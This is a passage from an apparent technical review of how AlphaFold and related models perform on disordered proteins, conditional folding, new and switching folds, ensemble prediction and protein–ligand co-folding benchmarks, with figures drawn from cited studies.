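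The organisers had to decide which residues to count as ordered, because a residue without an annotation in DisProt may be ordered or may belong to a disordered stretch that nobody has studied. In one test set, with 204 proteins, they counted every unannotated residue as ordered. The best AUC on it was 0.885, and no method based on AlphaFold ranked in the top ten. In another set, with 319 proteins, they counted a residue as ordered only if it was visible in a solved structure. The best AUC on this set was 0.955, and a measure of how exposed each part of the AlphaFold 2 structure is to water came third with 0.950. The same measure applied to AlphaFold 3 structures reached 0.947.

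The second set has more reliable labels, but it leaves out 38% of all residues because neither DisProt nor a solved structure covers them. The gap in scores between the two sets probably comes partly from wrong labels in the first and partly from borderline residues missing from the second. AlphaFold's score of 0.95 is good evidence that it can tell clear disorder from clear order, but there is no comparable score for the residues in between.

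On the second set, pLDDT alone ranked 11th for AlphaFold 2 and 13th for AlphaFold 3. Mehdiabadi and colleagues inspected the structures and saw that AlphaFold 3 often gave a higher pLDDT to regions that AlphaFold 2 had scored low. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* found that AlphaFold 3 estimated its own accuracy better than its predecessor on 93 protein domains from another blind test, but this improvement on folded domains did not extend to detecting disorder.

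### Regions that fold only under certain conditions

Alderson and colleagues found that many disordered regions do not have the low pLDDT expected of disorder. Of about 3.5 million human residues that their program classed as disordered, 14.3% had a pLDDT of at least 70, and 4.5% had one of at least 90. Among human regions with experimental evidence of disorder in DisProt, the share above 70 was nearly 30%, so errors by the program do not explain the high values. More than half of the high-scoring regions came from disordered stretches of 24 residues or longer, so they were not just short disordered ends of folded domains.

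The proposed explanation is conditional folding, in which a region that is disordered on its own takes a stable shape when it binds a partner or when the cell attaches a chemical group, such as phosphate, to it. AlphaFold 2 often predicts the folded form, although its input does not include the partner or the chemical group.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) makes it possible to check this, since the signal from each atom depends on whether it sits in a helix, a strand or neither. It is also a fair test, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 without NMR structures. Alderson and colleagues examined three well-studied proteins:

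- AlphaFold 2 drew α-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, as a long helix with high confidence. Free in solution, the protein has almost no stable structure. But when it attaches to small lipid bubbles, its first hundred or so residues do form a long helix.
- In ACTR, AlphaFold 2 drew two helices. The free protein forms the first of them only about 40% of the time and hardly forms the other. When ACTR binds its partner, it has three.
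- The prediction for 4E-BP2 contains four strands that match the form with phosphate attached to within 0.35 ångströms. It also contains short helices like those that appear when the protein has no phosphate and binds a different molecule. The two forms never occur together, so the predicted structure as a whole is one that the protein does not take.

Whether such a prediction is right depends on which state of the protein people are interested in. The α-synuclein helix is a useful model of the protein on a membrane but a bad model of it in solution, and its pLDDT is the same either way. Checking with programs that predict disorder from sequence might not have helped. Of four such programs, three classed α-synuclein as mostly ordered, and two did so for each of the other proteins.

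AlphaFold probably gets the folded form from the alignment. If a protein has to fold against its partner to function, evolution preserves the residues that hold the fold together, and their matched changes across species look the same whether the fold is permanent or temporary. Alderson and colleagues found that the confident regions were better conserved than the others, and that at most 4% of the confident regions resembled any sequence in the Protein Data Bank, so AlphaFold was not copying known structures. For four more proteins, they compared the predictions with experimental structures of the bound form. The differences were 0.5 and 2.1 ångströms for two crystal structures, and 1.6 and 5.0 ångströms for two NMR structures, a type excluded from training.

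This is a success outside the cases on which AlphaFold was scored, but an uneven one. In five databases of regions known to fold conditionally, 58.9% of residues had a pLDDT of at least 70, and the share ranged from 35% to 87% across databases. When pLDDT was used to distinguish about 1,400 such regions from about 500 that are not known to fold, the AUC was 0.76. *How AlphaFold2 Predicts Conditionally Folding Regions* (Anbo, Sakuma and colleagues, 2023) also found that some predictions matched the bound shape very well and others poorly.

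Alderson and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much of the disorder in human proteins is conditional. If about 15% of disordered residues have confident structures, and AlphaFold 2 detects only about 60% of conditional folding, the total could be as high as 0.15/0.60, or 25%. That assumes every confident structure is a real fold. If a third of them were false alarms, the estimate would drop to 0.10/0.60, about 17%. The rate of false alarms is unknown and difficult to measure, because a region with no known partner may have one that nobody has found. Even at 25%, most disordered regions in human proteins would function without ever folding.

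Some of the confident structures are hard to classify as right or wrong. Ataxin-8 consists of one methionine followed by 79 glutamines, and AlphaFold 2 predicted a single helix with a pLDDT above 90. Alderson and colleagues consider such lone helices physically plausible. *Fold or flop* examined 273 DisProt proteins without solved structures and found that in some groups AlphaFold 2 gave a definite structure, mostly long helices, to as many as 80% of the residues that experiments had shown to be disordered. It counts all of these predictions as errors, including any helix that forms only on binding.

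### What AlphaFold 2 draws when it has no answer

Most disordered residues do get a low pLDDT, but AlphaFold 2 still has to assign positions to their atoms. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, sorted the resulting predictions by two properties. One is packing, the number of contacts a residue has with distant parts of the chain. The other is geometry, meaning whether the prediction has bond angles and twists that are rare in real proteins.

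| Type of region with pLDDT below 70 | Packing | Impossible or rare geometry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | Good | Little | May be nearly correct |
| Pseudostructure | Poor | Little | Looks like fragments of helix or strand, but is misleading |
| Barbed wire | Poor | A lot | Positions carry no information |

Some researchers call predicted regions with wide loops and rows of protruding oxygen atoms "barbed wire", and others call them ribbons or spaghetti. A real chain could hardly take this shape, so it is not a prediction of what the protein does. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaFold/OpenFold prediction of experimentally unresolved proteins through novel metrics* reports that the positions different versions of the program give the same residue differ most in regions of very low confidence.

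When Williams and colleagues compared their categories with a large database of disorder annotations, barbed wire and pseudostructure mostly coincided with disorder, and near-predictive regions were associated with conditional folding. They had much less evidence for checking the near-predictive shapes themselves. Of 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, 129 had any experimental structure of the same protein, and only 35 (6%) had one that covered a substantial part of the low-confidence residues. Some of those 35 matched the experimental structure very well, including several parts of a large complex that starts protein production. But proteins with experimentally solved structures may be the ones with more stable folds.

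### Why AlphaFold 3 invents structure

AlphaFold 2 tends to draw disordered regions as loops resembling barbed wire, which are hard to mistake for a folded protein. AlphaFold 3's errors in these regions can be harder to recognize. It generates structures by diffusion and learned mostly from folded proteins, so it can draw a neat helix where none exists.

To discourage this, Abramson and colleagues added loose loops to the training data, taken from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes. They also added a term to AlphaFold 3's ranking of candidate structures that favours those with more surface exposed to water. Both changes make the predicted structures look more like AlphaFold 2's, but neither adds measurements of the shapes that disordered regions actually take.

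The training greatly reduced the invented structure but did not remove it. Abramson and colleagues show a prediction of the nuclear pore, the gateway into the cell's nucleus, that includes 1,854 residues the experiment did not locate. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted them as ribbons, while AlphaFold 3 predicted some as ordered structure. According to EMBL-EBI, since the ribbon shape may be missing, the main warning is the low pLDDT that usually marks such regions. Someone who opens the structure without colouring it by pLDDT could easily miss this warning.

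AlphaFold 3 can give a different structure for each random starting point, but Abramson and colleagues warn that repeated runs do not reproduce the ensemble, the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. The variation between runs comes from the network's uncertainty about structures like those in the archive, and the network was not trained to match how often a real protein takes each shape.

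### Two very different error rates

Evaluations differ on how well AlphaFold 3 predicts disorder. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, reported that its predictions disagreed with the DisProt database on 32% of residues, and they counted 22% as hallucinations. An evaluation from December 2025 found that its confidence score, pLDDT, predicts disorder in single chains well, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.693, about the same as AlphaFold 2. A coefficient of 1 means every residue is classified correctly, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

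The choice of proteins could explain much of the contrast. Gopalan and Narayanan picked 72 of the more than 3,000 proteins in DisProt, all of them more than 75% disordered. A program that correctly identifies 70% of disordered residues and 97% of ordered ones would have a correlation coefficient of about 0.70 on a test set with equal numbers of each. It would misclassify 12% of residues if a third of them were disordered, as in human proteins, but 27% if nine-tenths were. The same program can therefore have a high error rate on very disordered proteins and a good coefficient on a more even mixture.

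The 22% also combines different kinds of disagreement with DisProt. Gopalan and Narayanan treated a pLDDT above 70 as a prediction of order and anything lower as a prediction of disorder, and they counted mismatches in both directions. The total therefore includes residues that DisProt lists as ordered but AlphaFold 3 marks as uncertain, where the program's confidence was too low but it had not necessarily predicted a false structure. A false helix with a pLDDT of 40 counted as correct because its low confidence agrees with the annotation, even though it is a hallucination by the definition that Abramson and colleagues use.

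Conditional folding further complicates the count. Gopalan and Narayanan put confident predictions in a separate category, the remaining 10%, if DisProt records that the region can become ordered. But 45 of the 72 proteins had no such record, so every confident prediction for a disordered residue in them counted as a hallucination. One of the worst cases, with more than 70% of residues counted as hallucinations, was the von Hippel-Lindau tumour suppressor, although crystal structures of this protein bound to its partners have long been available. For 17 other proteins, they ran AlphaFold 3 again with a partner molecule included. The classification of 89% of residues stayed the same, as one would expect if the program had already predicted the bound form without the partner.

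Gopalan and Narayanan note the small sample and the crude threshold. Their result is good evidence that AlphaFold 3 can assign high confidence to residues that are disordered in isolation, but the 22% can't be used as the rate at which it wrongly predicts structure in human proteins.

The December 2025 evaluation was less favourable about complexes. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on average as AlphaFold 2, scoring 0.563 against 0.571 on DockQ, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the predicted contact between two proteins matches experiment. But ordinary features of the structure explained 58% of the variation in AlphaFold 2's success and only 42% in AlphaFold 3's, so it is harder to tell in advance when AlphaFold 3 will fail. Its repeated runs also converged on the same structure whether it was right or wrong, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a predicted complex is correct.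 *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions* notes that few solved structures exist for disordered regions in complexes, so neither program had many examples to learn from.

### Scoring the use instead of the shape

When there is no correct structure, researchers can still test whether a predicted one helps with a practical task. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DISPROTBENCH*, using structures from AlphaFold and other programs to predict which proteins interact and how drug-like molecules bind to their targets. The data included about a thousand proteins with long disordered regions and links to disease, and more than 100,000 interactions between proteins and small molecules.

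They also measured how much the uncertain parts of a structure affect the score. They removed all residues with a pLDDT below some threshold, repeated the task and subtracted the original score from the new one. If accuracy is 0.70 with the whole structure and 0.76 without the residues whose pLDDT is below 70, the difference is 0.06, and the uncertain residues were lowering accuracy.

Predictions of protein interactions became much worse in disordered regions, while the drug task held up fairly well. The drug result is less reassuring than it looks because many of the targets were receptors with an ordered pocket where the drug binds, so the disordered parts may have had little effect on the result. For one set of complexes, Zeng and colleagues also kept only those with a median pLDDT of at least 70, which removes many of the lowest-confidence predictions. A good score is useful to people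 who want to perform the task, but it cannot show that the proteins actually take the predicted shapes.

### Predicting the whole ensemble

Newer models try to generate the ensemble. The best known is Microsoft's BioEmu, which Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*. BioEmu takes AlphaFold 2's internal description of a protein and uses diffusion to produce thousands of structures, in proportions meant to match how often the protein takes each one. The researchers trained it on predicted structures, then on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion, and finally on about 500,000 measurements of protein stability.

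BioEmu was not trained on disordered proteins, yet the average sizes it predicted for them correlated well with experiment. It also predicted a flexible ensemble for complexin II, a disordered protein of 134 residues from nerve cells, with helices in the known places. Two physics-based simulations of the same protein disagreed with each other. One made it compact and rigid, and the other tended to dissolve the helices, so simulation cannot simply replace the missing reference structures.

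Lewis and colleagues would have liked BioEmu to estimate its own accuracy, as AlphaFold does with its pLDDT score. DeepMind could train pLDDT because the Protein Data Bank supplied true structures, but no such collection exists for ensembles. BioEmu models single chains at one temperature, without membranes, so the helix that α-synuclein forms on a membrane is outside its intended use.

Experiments can test an ensemble only through averages. In small-angle X-ray scattering, researchers send X-rays through a solution of the protein and work out the protein's average size and overall shape. NMR gives the average local geometry of the chain but little information about size. Scattering measures size through the average squared radius, which is the same whether every molecule has a radius of 30 ångströms or half have a radius of 20 and half 37.4. The full scattering pattern contains more detail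 and rules out some mixtures, but many different ensembles can still fit it.

*Advancing Protein Ensemble Predictions Across the Order–Disorder Continuum* introduced PeptoneBench, a benchmark that works with these averages. It calculates what each experiment would have measured if the predicted ensemble were correct and compares that with the real measurement. Its developers found that AlphaFold 2 and two newer programs became less accurate as disorder increased. They also trained their own model, PepTron, partly on artificial disordered ensembles, and reported that it matched BioEmu on disordered regions.

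Quinn and Bent used the same benchmark, with 439 scattering measurements and 659 sets of NMR measurements, but scored ordered and disordered proteins separately. In their results, a value near 1 means agreement within the expected error, and higher values mean worse agreement.

| Model | Scattering, ordered | Scattering, disordered | NMR, ordered | NMR, disordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioEmu | 2.06 | 3.50 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
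| IDPFold2 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| PepTron | 2.23 | 4.60 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| Quinn and Bent's model | 2.42 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| The same model with different disordered training data | 2.53 | 3.26 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

BioEmu has the best scattering score on ordered proteins and one of the worst on disordered ones, so its rank on one kind would poorly predict its rank on the other. PepTron scores worse than BioEmu here, contrary to its developers' summary, possibly because PeptoneBench can adjust the proportions of the shapes in an ensemble to fit the measurement before scoring. Quinn and Bent scored the ensembles as generated, since people who use a model on a new protein have no measurement to fit. The scattering scores come from only 34 disordered proteins, compared with 313 ordered ones.

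A rule from polymer physics offers a check that needs no measurements. A chain's size grows roughly as a power of its length, with an exponent of about 0.33 to 0.4 for folded proteins and 0.5 to 0.59 for disordered ones. The exponent for BioEmu's disordered proteins was 0.69, which suggests that it makes the longer ones too spread out. This is consistent with the correlation that Lewis and colleagues found, because predicted sizes can rise and fall with the real ones and still be too large.

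The last two rows of the table show that a good score on one average guarantees little else. Quinn and Bent first trained their model on simulations of disordered proteins tuned to give the right overall size. They then replaced these with ensembles assembled from short fragments of known structures, which have realistic local geometry. Agreement with NMR improved, but the scattering error on disordered proteins rose by 62%. An equal mixture of the two sources kept most of the improvement in NMR agreement with a much smaller rise in scattering error. Changes to the network's design made no detectable difference or made the results worse. The good scattering score also calls for some caution, because the developers of the simulation method tuned it to experimental data, and some of the same proteins may be in the benchmark.

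## New folds and proteins without known relatives

When a protein folds into one shape, researchers can compare a prediction with that shape, however unusual the protein is. They first have to decide which proteins are unusual, and a new sequence is often less novel than it looks.

A fold is the arrangement of a protein's helices and strands in space and the order in which the chain links them. Proteins with very different sequences often share a fold. CATH, a classification of protein domains, sorts them first by class (for example, mainly helices or mainly strands), then by architecture, the overall arrangement of the helices and strands. The next level, topology, also includes how the chain links them and is closest to what biologists mean by a fold. Within a topology, domains with a common ancestor form a superfamily.

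### Four ways for a protein to be new

AlphaFold 2 uses an alignment of related sequences, any solved structures of relatives, and what it learned from its training structures. Different kinds of novelty make different sources less useful.

- The sequence is new but the fold is known. AlphaFold loses very little, because the training data contain the same arrangement in other proteins.
- The fold is new. No template shows the whole arrangement, and neither did any training structure. The alignment may still be rich, and matched changes in it still indicate which residues touch.
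- The protein has few or no known relatives. Biologists call it an orphan. Its alignment is thin or empty, so AlphaFold has to work mostly from the sequence and its training.
- The protein is known, but it also takes a second shape with a different fold. Biologists call such proteins fold switchers. The alignment may mix evidence for both shapes or favour one, and the training data may contain only one.

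Proteins with familiar folds can pass the usual filters for a test set, a later release date and a limit on sequence similarity to the training data. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) used about 440,000 domains classified by CATH, which had only 1,385 topologies, an average of more than 300 domains per topology. A newly released structure is therefore likely to have a known fold.

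Sequence similarity can mislead about structure in both directions. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied relatives of the bacterial protein RfaH that also switch between folds, although their sequences are less than 35% identical to RfaH's. They also studied BCCIPα and BCCIPβ, two versions of a human protein whose sequences are 80% identical but whose experimental structures are completely different.

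### Blind tests without templates

AlphaFold 2 became well known through a round of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test held every two years since 1994. Laboratories about to publish a protein structure give the organisers its sequence, and research groups submit predictions before the structure is released. Assessors used to treat proteins without a template as a separate, much harder category. In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 did nearly as well on them as on the easier ones, and the organisers merged the categories starting with the next round, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*.

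For the main phase of CASP16, in 2024, Yuan and colleagues assessed 74 domains or groups of domains from 42 targets. They found no significant link between prediction quality and whether a search could find a template. For every domain, at least one submitted prediction had the right fold. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) likewise concluded that there is barely any room left to improve backbone predictions for single proteins.

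This is good evidence that AlphaFold does not need a template, but weaker evidence about new folds. A protein without a detectable template can still have a familiar fold, so the comparison mostly tests new sequences. The sample is also small. If the 42 targets were independent, 42 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%, and the bound is looser for the targets without templates because there were fewer of them.

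The success rate is also based on the best prediction from more than 100 groups, most of which used AlphaFold 2 and nearly half of which used AlphaFold 3. Someone who runs AlphaFold once may do worse. One target was a viral protein that the laboratory had cut short. Most groups predicted that its end would extend as a helix, but in the experimental structure it folds back and forms a strand beside the others. Very few predictions got this right, and several of those came from a group that generates unusually many candidates. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut changed the protein's shape and that current programs respond too little to such changes. Most groups also predicted long, straight helices for two small domains whose real helices bend.

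Alignment depth affected prediction quality more than the presence of a template did. Predictions tended to be better for proteins with many varied relatives. Viral proteins, which often evolve quickly and have few known relatives, were among the harder ones to predict.

The organisers chose the targets for CASP17, the 2026 round, with such weaknesses in mind. CASP (2026) describes a plateau in performance after CASP16 and lists viral proteins, shallow alignments, membrane proteins and very large proteins as priorities. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins. The team combined several prediction programs and selected among their candidate structures. The report gives rankings but no measurements of accuracy, so it cannot show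 whether anyone has got past the plateau.

### Training without whole kinds of structure

A more direct way to test AlphaFold on new folds is to leave some folds out of its training data. DeepMind did not publish the code or all the data needed to retrain AlphaFold 2, so Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, a copy that anyone can train. After showing that it matched the original, they trained new copies from scratch on reduced data and tested them on the kinds of structure they had left out. Weather researchers have run a similar test by removing the strongest storms from a model's training data.

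They worked at three levels of CATH:

- For topologies, they set 100 aside at random, trained copies on all or some of the others, and tested them on one protein from each of the 100.
- For architectures, they set five aside and tested the copies on 20 proteins from each.
- For classes, they trained one copy on 15,400 mainly helical chains and another on 21,100 chains made mainly of strands. They tested both on domains that mix the two.

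None of the copies had templates. The researchers also stopped training early, because OpenFold reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of the training time.

The copy trained on only 5% of the available topologies had an lDDT near 60 out of 100 on topologies absent from its training data. A copy trained on a single architecture also peaked near 60 on the withheld architectures. Both copies in the class experiment scored above 70. These scores are high for such restricted training, since structural models with the wrong fold have a median of about 20, but they are well below the 90 that a fully trained OpenFold reaches on recent structures.

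The three experiments used different test proteins, so Ahdritz and colleagues also scored every copy on one set of nearly 200 recent structures.

| Share of the available kinds kept in training | lDDT after reducing topologies | lDDT after reducing architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| 10% | 67.8 | 62.7 |
| 5% | 56.7 | 58.6 |

Removing half the topologies from the training data lowered the score by two points, and removing 95% lowered it by 24. Some of that loss comes from having less data, but variety also matters. A copy of the model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random.

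A prediction can score fairly well on lDDT while getting the type of structure wrong, because lDDT rewards approximately correct distances. For example, the copy trained on mainly helical proteins predicted the helices of a rice protein accurately. For a human protein made almost entirely of strands, it got the approximate shape but failed to form proper sheets and put a small helix in the wrong place. The copy trained on strands made the opposite mistakes.

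Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as how short fragments fold and how changes in the alignment relate to contacts, and much less from whole folds. That would explain why it can assemble familiar pieces into an arrangement it was never trained on. The class experiment is a little easier than it sounds, because the mainly helical proteins contain a few strands and the other group contains a few helices. The researchers also withheld structures but not alignments, so their results support the claim that the network can transfer to new folds when a protein has a good alignment, but provide little evidence about proteins without known relatives.

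### Predictions that came before the experiment

Programs like AlphaFold have predicted many structures unlike any that laboratories have solved. *Investigating the ability of deep learning-based structure prediction to extrapolate* describes two large surveys. In one, Bordin and colleagues found 25 superfamilies outside the existing CATH categories among more than 365,000 confident AlphaFold 2 predictions. A superfamily is a narrower category than a fold, so some of the 25 may have known folds. In the other, Lin and colleagues used ESMFold, a program that works from a single sequence, to predict structures for more than 600 million sequences from environmental and clinical samples, many of them far from anything in the training data.

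*Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (2023) grouped known protein sequences to find families whose function nobody had described. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that a new atlas of ESMFold2 predictions further enlarges the collection of predicted structures.

A confident prediction of a new fold remains a hypothesis until a laboratory solves the structure, but there is good evidence that predictions can be right before then. *Target highlights in CASP14* mentions five targets whose structures laboratories solved with the help of submitted predictions. X-ray crystallography measures only part of the information needed to calculate a structure, and an approximate model can supply the rest. A badly wrong model usually fails to produce a structure that fits the data, so these five cases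 also confirm the predictions, though they do not establish that any of the folds was new.

Confirming predictions on a larger scale is not yet feasible. Even if every structure in the Protein Data Bank had confirmed a different ESMFold prediction, fewer than one in 2,000 of the 600 million predictions would be confirmed. The number of confirmed new folds must be far smaller, because most structures in the archive have folds that were already known. The five CASP14 cases and the surveys' 25 superfamilies cannot be combined into a success rate because they are different sets of predictions.

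### Orphans and designed proteins

AlphaFold has little or no evolutionary evidence for an orphan protein. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the original AlphaFold 2 work that reliable predictions need an alignment of at least about 32 sequences. EMBL-EBI says that AlphaFold 3 also has trouble with orphans, and suggests generating many predictions and ranking them. This helps only if the correct structure is among the predictions and ranks near the top.

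Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold can accurately predict only a small fraction of natural proteins without an alignment, which suggests that it has learned some physical or chemical regularities. When there is no alignment, the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends protein language models (such as the one inside ESMFold), which learn patterns from huge numbers of single sequences. However, groups that relied on language models alone in CASP15 usually did worse than groups using networks like AlphaFold, and no group relied on language models alone in CASP16.

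General-purpose AI agents also depend on databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) reported that leading coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases. Without the databases, their accuracy fell sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, though designers often start from a known fold. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* tested AlphaFold 2 on versions of the Rossmann fold, a fold common in nature, in which designers had changed the position of some helices. AlphaFold 2 came within 1.5 ångströms of the intended structure for 56.6% of the test designs. After further training on other designs, it did so for 97%.

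Both figures measure agreement with the designers' own model, so they are not accuracy rates in the usual sense. If a design folds differently from the plan, a program that disagrees with the plan may be right. To make the test harder, the researchers excluded any design whose reshaped helices lay within 2 ångströms of those in a training design. They still concluded from the 97% that the test was probably easy, so the limit on similarity had not guaranteed much novelty.

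### Proteins with a second fold

RfaH is a protein that helps bacteria control their genes. At rest, one end of it is a bundle of helices, but that end refolds into a sheet of strands when RfaH binds to a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that reads it. Lee and Porter (2026) write in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that proteins that switch folds like this may make up 4–5% of proteins.

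Chakravarty and colleagues, from the same research group, collected 92 fold switchers for which laboratories had solved both shapes. Both shapes were public before DeepMind trained the tested version of AlphaFold 2, and both were in OpenFold's training set, so AlphaFold 2 had very probably learned from them. The researchers counted a prediction method as successful on a protein if it produced both shapes, judging only the region that changes.

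Standard runs of AlphaFold 2 succeeded on 11 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 7, even though the researchers supplied as many binding partners as its server allowed. AF-Cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group, succeeded on 18. All the methods together produced more than 280,000 structures and captured both shapes of 32 proteins, or 35%.

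The researchers then tested seven proteins outside the training data. Five were distant relatives of RfaH. The sixth was Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature, and the seventh was BCCIPα. After about 280,000 further predictions, they counted one of the seven as a success, the relative whose switching region was most similar to RfaH's.

The contrast between 35% and one in seven is, on its own, weak evidence of memorisation, in which a network reproduces structures from its training data instead of working them out. If the true success rate outside the training data were also 35%, seven independent attempts would still have a 24% chance of producing one success or none. Five of these seven proteins are related, so the attempts are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still.

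The counting also differed, as the 32 successes included low-confidence predictions. AF-Cluster produced both folds for four of the five relatives of RfaH, but the researchers did not count its helical predictions because their average pLDDT was 50 or less. They had reason to exclude them, since AF-Cluster also produced low-confidence helices for two relatives that do not switch folds. Counting the four cases with both folds would have raised the total to at least four in seven. BCCIPα is also a doubtful case, because nobody has shown that it switches folds.

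Their experiments on individual proteins are more persuasive. They gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of the switching end of RfaH, without an alignment, and passed it through the network once. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, as in the archive's structure of the resting protein. But in the laboratory, this end forms a sheet when separated from the rest of the protein. A general tendency of such sequences to form helices might explain that error. The result for XCL1, an immune protein that can form a pair, is harder to explain. AlphaFold 2 predicted the paired structure correctly from the sequence alone, although none of the methods that used an alignment could infer it.

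### Memory, alignments and rules of folding

Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who introduced AF-Cluster in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, propose a different explanation. They began with KaiB, a protein in the internal clock of some bacteria, which has one fold by day and another by night. AlphaFold 2 predicted the daytime fold when the alignment contained only KaiB's 50 closest relatives, and the night-time fold when given the full alignment. They suggested that relatives preserve evidence of different folds and that a mixed alignment hides the evidence for one of them.

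Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, objected that randomly chosen sequences worked better than clusters, and that AF-Cluster mistook some single-fold relatives of KaiB for fold switchers. In reply, according to Lee and Porter, Wayment-Steele and colleagues identified 12 of 345 clusters from which AlphaFold 2 predicted a correct shape of RfaH or another fold switcher, Mad2, at least half the time. When they shuffled the columns of these alignments, which should destroy the matched changes, AlphaFold 2 predicted a correct shape less often.

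CFold, a retrained version of the AlphaFold 2 network, makes it possible to test how much the training structures contribute. Bryant and Noé trained it without templates and without the alternative shapes of proteins that have more than one. CFold predicted 57% of the withheld shapes correctly, but mainly those that differ little or moderately from the shape it was trained on. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, found that it failed to predict the withheld shapes of fold switchers. Lee and Porter later gave CFold the 12 clusters from the reply and generated 1,200 structures, none of which matched an experimental structure.

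Both sides' results can be true. The shuffling experiment suggests that AlphaFold 2 uses information in the clusters, and CFold suggests that this information is not enough unless the second fold was in the training data. The alignment may then act as a cue for a stored structure. CFold did predict the main fold of RfaH and of Mad2 from full alignments, so it could still use alignments. But it was trained on less data than AlphaFold 2, and small clusters contain little information for any network, so these limits may explain part of its failure.

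AlphaFold therefore seems to have learned general rules for turning an alignment into a structure, and the OpenFold experiments show that these rules extend to folds outside the training data. It has not learned the physics of folding well enough to work out which other shapes a protein can take, or when it takes them. Memorized training structures partly make up for this and can be useful. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicted the helical fold of a variant of Sa1 when researchers aligned the sequence with a single relative that has this fold.

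The same tendency can lead AlphaFold to assign a protein the structure of a close relative when the real one is different. It wrongly predicts that the inactive precursor of interleukin-18, an immune signalling protein, has the same structure as the finished protein. Another example is BCCIPα, whose closest match in the archive differs from it by 9.9 ångströms. AlphaFold repeatedly gave it the structure of BCCIPβ and never the one found by experiment, even with the binding partner included. The laboratory solved BCCIPα only while it was attached to that partner. Nobody has determined the structure of the free protein, so AlphaFold's prediction might still be right for that form.

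## Protein complexes with unfamiliar drug molecules

AlphaFold can rely on an alignment of related sequences to predict a new fold, but the alignment contains no evidence about a newly designed molecule. AlphaFold 3 depends mostly on the solved complexes in its training data to position such a molecule against the protein, and drug researchers often work on molecules unlike any in those complexes.

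A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein. A drug-like ligand usually sits in a pocket of the protein, and its pose is its position, orientation and shape there. Chemists who know the pose can see which parts of the molecule to change to make it bind more tightly. Traditional docking programs such as Vina start from a known protein structure, try many poses and rank them with an approximate physical formula. AlphaFold 3 starts from the protein's sequence and a description of how the ligand's atoms are bonded, and predicts both structures together, an approach called co-folding. Several other models do the same, including Chai-1, Protenix, Boltz-1 and its successor Boltz-2, and most of them closely resemble AlphaFold 3 in design and training.

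A predicted pose usually passes if its root mean square distance from the experimental pose is within 2 ångströms, the threshold used in the PoseBusters test. A pose can pass and still be physically impossible, for example because ligand atoms overlap with protein atoms, or because part of the molecule is a mirror image of the real one. Stricter tests therefore also check the geometry. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that, by distance alone, AlphaFold 3 passed on about 81% of the PoseBusters complexes, and on more than 93% when given the pocket's location. Vina, also given the pocket, passed on about 60%.

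### Sorting the test by similarity

Even complexes released after a model's training cutoff can closely resemble older ones. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much this matters. It has 2,600 complexes, with 3,047 ligands, that the Protein Data Bank released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix. For each complex they searched the older structures for the closest match, using the score

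similarity = 100 × ligand overlap × pocket coverage

Ligand overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two ligands fill the same space and put similar chemical features, such as rings and charged groups, in the same places. Pocket coverage is the share of residues around the new ligand that line up with residues around the old one. If the overlap is 0.7 and the coverage is 0.9, the similarity is 63 (0.7 × 0.9 × 100). If the same ligand sits in a pocket with a coverage of only 0.2, the similarity is 14.

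They also made the criterion for success stricter. A ligand had to lie within 2 ångströms and also score above 0.8 on a version of lDDT that compares distances between ligand and protein. About 8% of all predictions met the first condition and failed the second, typically because the ligand was in place but the pocket around it was wrong.

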